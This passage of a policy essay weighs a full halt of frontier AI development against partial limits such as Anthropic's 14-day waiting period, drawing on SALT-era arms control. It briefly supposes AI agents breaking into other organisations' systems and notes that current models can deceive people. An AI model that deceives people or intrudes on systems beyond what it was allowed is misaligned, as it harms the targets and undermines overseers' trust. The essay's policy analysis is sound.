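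Retaliation also offers no protection against a company's own model. A government refrains from launching missiles because it fears the response, but companies do not intend their agents to break into other organisations' systems, so threatening the companies with a counterattack would not prevent the break-ins. Rivals' interests overlap more than they did in SALT, since each would benefit if the other's models were safer. A developer also has reason to slow down alone if it believes its own next model is dangerous. The superpowers had no comparable reason to slow down alone, because more secure missiles made their owner safer.

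### A partial limit or a halt

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had at first read Amodei as proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after learning of the 14-day wait. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If so, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days, and Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months.

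Those who prefer a halt can also argue that partial limits help to keep the race going. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts careful practices and others copy them. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If a modest waiting period makes that race look responsible, it could help the race continue, as Kistiakowsky thought Vladivostok had done for the missile race.

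So far there is little evidence of this. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of its announcement, which suggests that investors expected the restraint to cost little. But a day's trading is not evidence of whether legislators would otherwise have stopped AI development. None of the three bills before Congress would impose a general halt, and even the weaker ones have not passed.

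The best argument for a partial limit is that a halt may be unobtainable. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An American halt would not bind China, and a joint halt would require the two governments to agree on inspections that neither has yet discussed in public. A single company could adopt a waiting period on its own, or Congress could impose one with a single act. If a halt is unobtainable, rejecting partial limits leaves companies free to go as fast as they can.

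Partial limits also give researchers more time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 flaws in its own systems. The delay was a real restraint by the test used for SALT, since the company says that it had planned to start in November and that no incident forced it to wait. Outsiders cannot confirm that the model would otherwise have been ready.

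Incrementalists have less time in AI than they had in arms control. Nineteen years passed between SALT I's limits on launchers and START I's cuts in warheads, and the missiles of 1991 were still recognisably those of 1972. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. He describes Anthropic's 14-day wait as a small first step and says the company may lengthen it. But a company whose compute quadruples every year would have 16 times as much after two years. To follow SALT's path from loose limits to strict ones, companies and governments would have to agree on each new limit within months.
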